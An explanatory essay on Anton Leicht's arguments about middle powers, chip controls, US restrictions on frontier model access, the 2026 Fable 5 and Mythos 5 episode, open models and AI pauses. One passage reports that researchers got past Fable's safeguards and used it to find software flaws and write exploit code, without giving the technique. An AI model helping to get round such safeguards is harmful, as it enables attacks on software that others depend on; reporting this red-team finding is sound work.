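The project would copy the structure of an American AI company and hire heavily from its competitors. Member governments would pay most of the money in advance, with no right to take it back. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model within two years. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, because Britain, Japan and South Korea still hope to do better through their own ties with Washington. He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

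The chips would have to come from Nvidia, and the US could easily block the sale. Leicht sees two defences. Nvidia wants more customers and has influence in Washington, a reason for sales to China that does apply to Europe. The members could also threaten to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if the East Asian countries joined, memory chips. He hopes this would turn Nvidia into an advocate for the project. He also expects American officials to assume the project will fail, and so to sell the chips rather than endanger their own supply.

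Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj points out that ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch almost no leverage in past negotiations over export controls. It attracted more American pressure instead, because the US could retaliate over security, finance and trade. Leicht thinks a whole bloc would do better than one country, but the threat of an embargo is weakest for the coalition he thinks most feasible. Its members would bring little beyond ASML, since the memory makers are in South Korea and much of the other chipmaking equipment comes from Japan. An embargo would also hurt TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Leicht would like Taiwan to join.

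The reply recommends that the allies first pool their supply-chain leverage to bargain for American models, and attempt the $500 billion project only if that fails. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) also find such leverage valuable in almost every future they consider. Bargaining first makes sense and is close to what Leicht recommends in practice, but if it failed, the allies would start building later and pay more.

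### Would a cheaper model be enough?

Other advocates of sovereignty want a less ambitious project. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers share an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, which would keep the market competitive without their having to build the best model. Leicht rejects this as a substitute for the full project. He argues that if the US restricts access to its best models, followers will find them harder to copy and a second-best model won't protect anyone, while if the US keeps access open, importing is cheaper than building a shared model.

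That leaves out the cases in between, such as a price rise or a cutoff of a few months, when a slightly worse model would be very useful. Leicht wants a developer like Mistral as a fallback, and he concedes that followers reduce American companies' leverage a little. He also expects followers to drop further behind as the frontier becomes less visible. There was little sign of this by August 2026, when GPPi described several recent Chinese open models as close to the frontier.

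His proposals are more exposed to doubts about whether the US will keep its commitments. In *The Moonshot* Leicht writes that no economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration". If so, lobbying by AI companies probably wouldn't either. He told 80,000 Hours that exemptions for allies are common and that Washington gives up little by granting them, so a host country may only need someone with access to the administration and a reason to ask for one. That is plausible for an ordinary commercial restriction, but less so when the US is using access to win a trade dispute, as Leicht says it did with Britain, or when it no longer needs what its allies supply. Forethought, a research group, takes that last possibility seriously enough to discuss giving allies the means to destroy American data centres if the US withdraws access.

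Shamir wants Europe to both host American data centres and develop its own frontier models. Leicht prefers to try access deals first. He told Reed that he would favour the allied project if governments really wanted it and the US either blocked those deals or restricted chips for allied data centres. The November 2026 regulation does neither, since none of the five countries it singles out as diversion risks is in his proposed coalition.

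## How does Leicht connect control of chips and models to safety?

Leicht thinks safety depends mostly on several governments and companies sharing control of AI, and on societies being able to defend themselves against misuse. He wants American companies to build large data centres in many allied countries, and he opposes halting data-centre construction to stop AI development. Supporters of compute governance, which uses control over chips and data centres to monitor, steer or restrict AI development, tend to see a new cluster as something to watch and perhaps limit. Leicht agrees with them that AI is easier to govern because it depends on chips.

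### Why chips are a point of control

The best-known case for compute governance is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because training a frontier model takes a cluster too large to hide easily, sellers can refuse a buyer, regulators can count chips, and only a few companies make chips. A government that tracks chips can therefore see who is able to train a dangerous model, and can withhold chips from a developer that breaks the rules. They also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

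Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, supported the Diffusion Rule on security grounds. In April 2025 it asked the US government to lower the number of chips a middle-tier buyer could order without a licence, because smugglers might exploit the exemption. It also suggested letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips.

In March 2026 Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that AI's dependence on hardware was one of the luckier features of its development. Nobody can build a frontier model in secret with a handful of chips, so policymakers only have to keep track of a few large companies. Limits on hardware also slow progress enough to give some time to respond to new risks. Liberal democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their legislatures some power over the technology.

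### How controls spread from chips to models

Leicht predicted in *The Awareness Gap* in June 2025 that the US might later control models directly. He expected restrictions on where companies could host or export the weights of frontier models, since adversaries might steal them from a poorly protected data centre. He also expected restrictions on who could use the models over the internet. He considered restrictions on use more brazen but very powerful, because the US could attach conditions to access if much of the world relied on American models. He thought the Trump administration was not inclined to impose either kind yet, but said middle powers shouldn't count on that lasting.

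Companies restricted access first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, only to selected organisations. By June about 200 firms had access through a programme called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

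Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either version without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

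| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Available to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | No licence needed for a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to a set of US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners |

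Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, an American licence requirement could not have kept that ability from foreigners. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, although it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

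To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained another filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

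Leicht correctly predicted that Washington would restrict who could use a model, and it took only a year. His prediction about model weights has not come true so far, because the November 2026 regulation removed the Diffusion Rule's control on them.

Washington could easily restrict access again. Lutnick restricted it by sending one company a letter saying that it needed a licence, a step that requires no published rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal basis is less certain, because it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

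### Was Fable a test of access parity?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours while Fable was offline, Leicht called the case a "red herring" for access parity because Americans had lost the model too. He also argued that a model too dangerous for allies would normally be too dangerous for the American public, whom developers barely vet.

Leicht is right about the outcome, but the order itself treated Americans and foreigners differently. It let Anthropic keep serving Americans and barred every foreigner without a licence. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. Leicht expects developers to check customers' identities more strictly in future, and a company that did so could obey the same order without cutting off any Americans.

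The order also restricted access by citizenship, whereas access parity concerns markets. Anthropic would have had to refuse a German in Texas but could have served an American in Berlin. A contract promising Germany the same models as the US market would need to cover such cases.

Access parity would not have covered Mythos 5, which was never on the open market and which American organisations got back first. Reed cited a *Wired* report that Lutnick's order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials alleged had ties to China. Anthropic's account mentions only the Amazon report. If *Wired* is right, an ally's access to the most sensitive models can depend on US officials' view of a single company, and hosting a data centre won't do much to secure that access.

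Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had called on the US to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the affair had made export controls on models much more realistic in Washington. He had thought allies would have at least another year to arrange compute for access.

### Why Leicht expects access to keep narrowing

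A month before the order, Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that security concerns, scarce compute and government leverage would each restrict access to frontier models and would reinforce one another.

A developer with a dangerous new model can give it first to defenders, who fix the flaws it finds, then to vetted customers, and to the public only when it is no longer the most advanced. Leicht expects the US government to turn this voluntary practice into a rule. Officials may not trust developers to keep criminals out, and an intelligence agency might want to exploit newly discovered software flaws before companies fix them. The events of June fit this fairly well. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The public got a version of Mythos two months after the first selected firms did, and Fable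 passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model.

Security also means preventing theft and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. Leicht wrote in May that companies six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owed part of their success to distillation. Distillation requires almost unrestricted use of the leading models. A developer can't easily recover its research costs if competitors copy each model within six months, so he expects developers to restrict access even if the government doesn't make them.

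Leicht thinks falling costs won't end the shortage of compute, because they make last year's abilities cheap while the newest models keep getting more expensive to run. He expects the US to put its own buyers first when supply is short, and compares this with the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Leicht can imagine a similar rule that gives American companies priority access to the output of American models.

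BIS adopted a milder form of the idea in January 2026, when it made exporters of the H200 certify that US customers would face no delay. But both measures put Americans ahead of Chinese buyers. Putting Americans ahead of German or Korean buyers would be a much bigger step, which the US has not taken with chips.

Finally, Leicht thinks that officials who control access for security reasons will eventually use it to win other disputes, as they have used intelligence and technology deals. The Fable case doesn't show this happening. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and they lifted them about two weeks later. Politics may still have played a part, because Anthropic was already feuding with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March.

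### Are open models falling behind?

Restricting American models matters less if other countries can download open models that are almost as good. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he expects open models to fall further behind. American companies have more compute and can use their best models to develop better ones while denying competitors the same help. Fable already limits its assistance with frontier AI research.

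This had not happened on general benchmarks by December 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months in October. Neither figure includes models that companies keep for themselves, so Leicht could be right about the most advanced models even if public benchmarks show little change.

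Even so, a three-month gap weakens Leicht's claim that countries without the newest American models would be badly handicapped, at least in ordinary business. Supporters of chip controls had also hoped to keep Chinese developers further behind, though the gap might be even smaller without the controls. With a gap this short, limiting access to a model like Mythos gives defenders perhaps half a year before attackers can download something comparable. Leicht similarly says that a follower who stayed four months behind would put American defenders "on a clock".

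### Better defences and more data centres

If restrictions only buy time, someone has to use that time to prepare. In *Cut Off*, Leicht first recommends making powerful models less dangerous to release. For example, if countries screened protein manufacturing and built other defences against biological attack, governments would have less reason to withhold a model with advanced biological skills. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also puts resilience first. It warns that a focus on restricting access could divert money from fixing software and leave the benefits of AI with a few governments and companies.

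Leicht also wants developers to monitor their customers for distillation before the government imposes cruder measures. He thinks countries that hope to host American models should secure their data centres so that companies can run models there without a serious risk of theft. The Diffusion Rule required much the same of authorised operators.

Leicht also wants many more data centres, because a shortage of compute leads to rationing. He tells people who oppose rapid construction on safety grounds to "think again". He considers unequal access itself a danger, because it could revive old conflicts and destabilise the countries left behind.

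This doesn't answer the opponents' main worry. Companies can use many of the same chips to train a more powerful model, so adding capacity to relieve a shortage could also speed up the development opponents fear. Governments could reduce that risk by reserving new capacity for inference. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that slowing down this way, by shifting effort from developing models to using them and strengthening defences, would probably work well if countries could coordinate it reliably.

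His other safety argument for data centres abroad is that they could help allies prevent reckless decisions. He thinks that losing control of a powerful AI system would involve both technical failures and foolish choices, such as deploying an unsafe system with plenty of compute and internet access. One volatile government or company is more likely to make such a choice than a group whose members can stop one another. Allies that host some of the compute and supply some of the equipment could threaten to withdraw them. For similar reasons, he would prefer that a Western alliance, rather than the US alone, hold a decisive advantage over its rivals.

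Leicht concedes that he can't trace each step from a data centre in Japan to a safer decision about superintelligence. He also now treats the ability to withhold chipmaking equipment as a safeguard, which is in some tension with his 2025 warning that struggling middle powers might use it to obstruct AI. He may think prosperous partners would use this ability more responsibly than desperate outsiders, but partners would also have more to lose by using it at all.

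### Why he opposes a pause

Some safety advocates want to use the dependence on chips to stop frontier development. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this would deprive the US of its main advantages over China, which are its frontier models and compute. Even if both countries stopped developing frontier models, China could keep improving its chipmaking and spreading existing AI through its economy. A fair deal would have to slow those activities too, and he doubts that China would agree or that anyone could verify compliance.

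This argument assumes that the American lead in compute is worth protecting, which is also the premise of the chip controls on China. Leicht does not say which chip sales would endanger that lead.

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause would probably fail on safety grounds as well, which matters to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and might gladly give up a lead over China. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of data centres. If only the US stopped, he writes, compute, money and talent would move elsewhere, possibly beyond the reach of democracies. Preventing this would take a treaty, and a single country that stayed out could become a haven for AI companies. He expects the politicians and campaigners behind a pause, many of whom care more about jobs or the environment than about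 AI safety, to pass the domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the essay, objects that he treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. He thinks the present course is better than average, so a new draw would probably be worse. The reply argues that a pause could improve the odds if researchers used it to make AI safer. Leicht doubts that a short one would achieve much. He told 80,000 Hours that the six-month pause that campaigners wanted three years earlier would hardly have prepared anyone for the abilities models have now.

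A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* notes that the Sanders bill restricts chip exports, although Leicht suggests that the politics would strip out those restrictions. The bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to any country without laws that protect humanity from AI's risks and protect workers and the environment. Taken literally, it could cut off close allies that the Diffusion Rule exempted. Leicht knew about this clause and thought it inadequate, because supply chains would move over time and companies could gather the chips already abroad.

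Leicht does have some sympathy for a narrower ban on AI systems that improve themselves inside a company faster than any government can follow. Otherwise he prefers steps that don't restrict chips. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent audits, and legislate on specific problems as auditors find them.

### His advice to safety advocates abroad

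Leicht is even more sceptical of attempts to slow or steer American AI from outside the US. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he told safety advocates in other countries to stop trying this through EU regulation, UN agreements or threats to American companies. He argued that Washington would not accept such pressure, and that campaigners who asked their governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause would lose influence at home. He also criticised advocates who hesitated to support European data centres for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race.

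Leicht would rather they helped their own governments prepare for AI that others build. A European government that can't regulate frontier models effectively still has good reason to fund defences against their misuse. He also accepts that middle powers might regain some influence over AI development if they first became stronger.

Technical cooperation already gives outsiders a role, though a smaller one. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic. Working with the company in this way is closer to what Leicht recommends than to the pressure campaigns he criticises.
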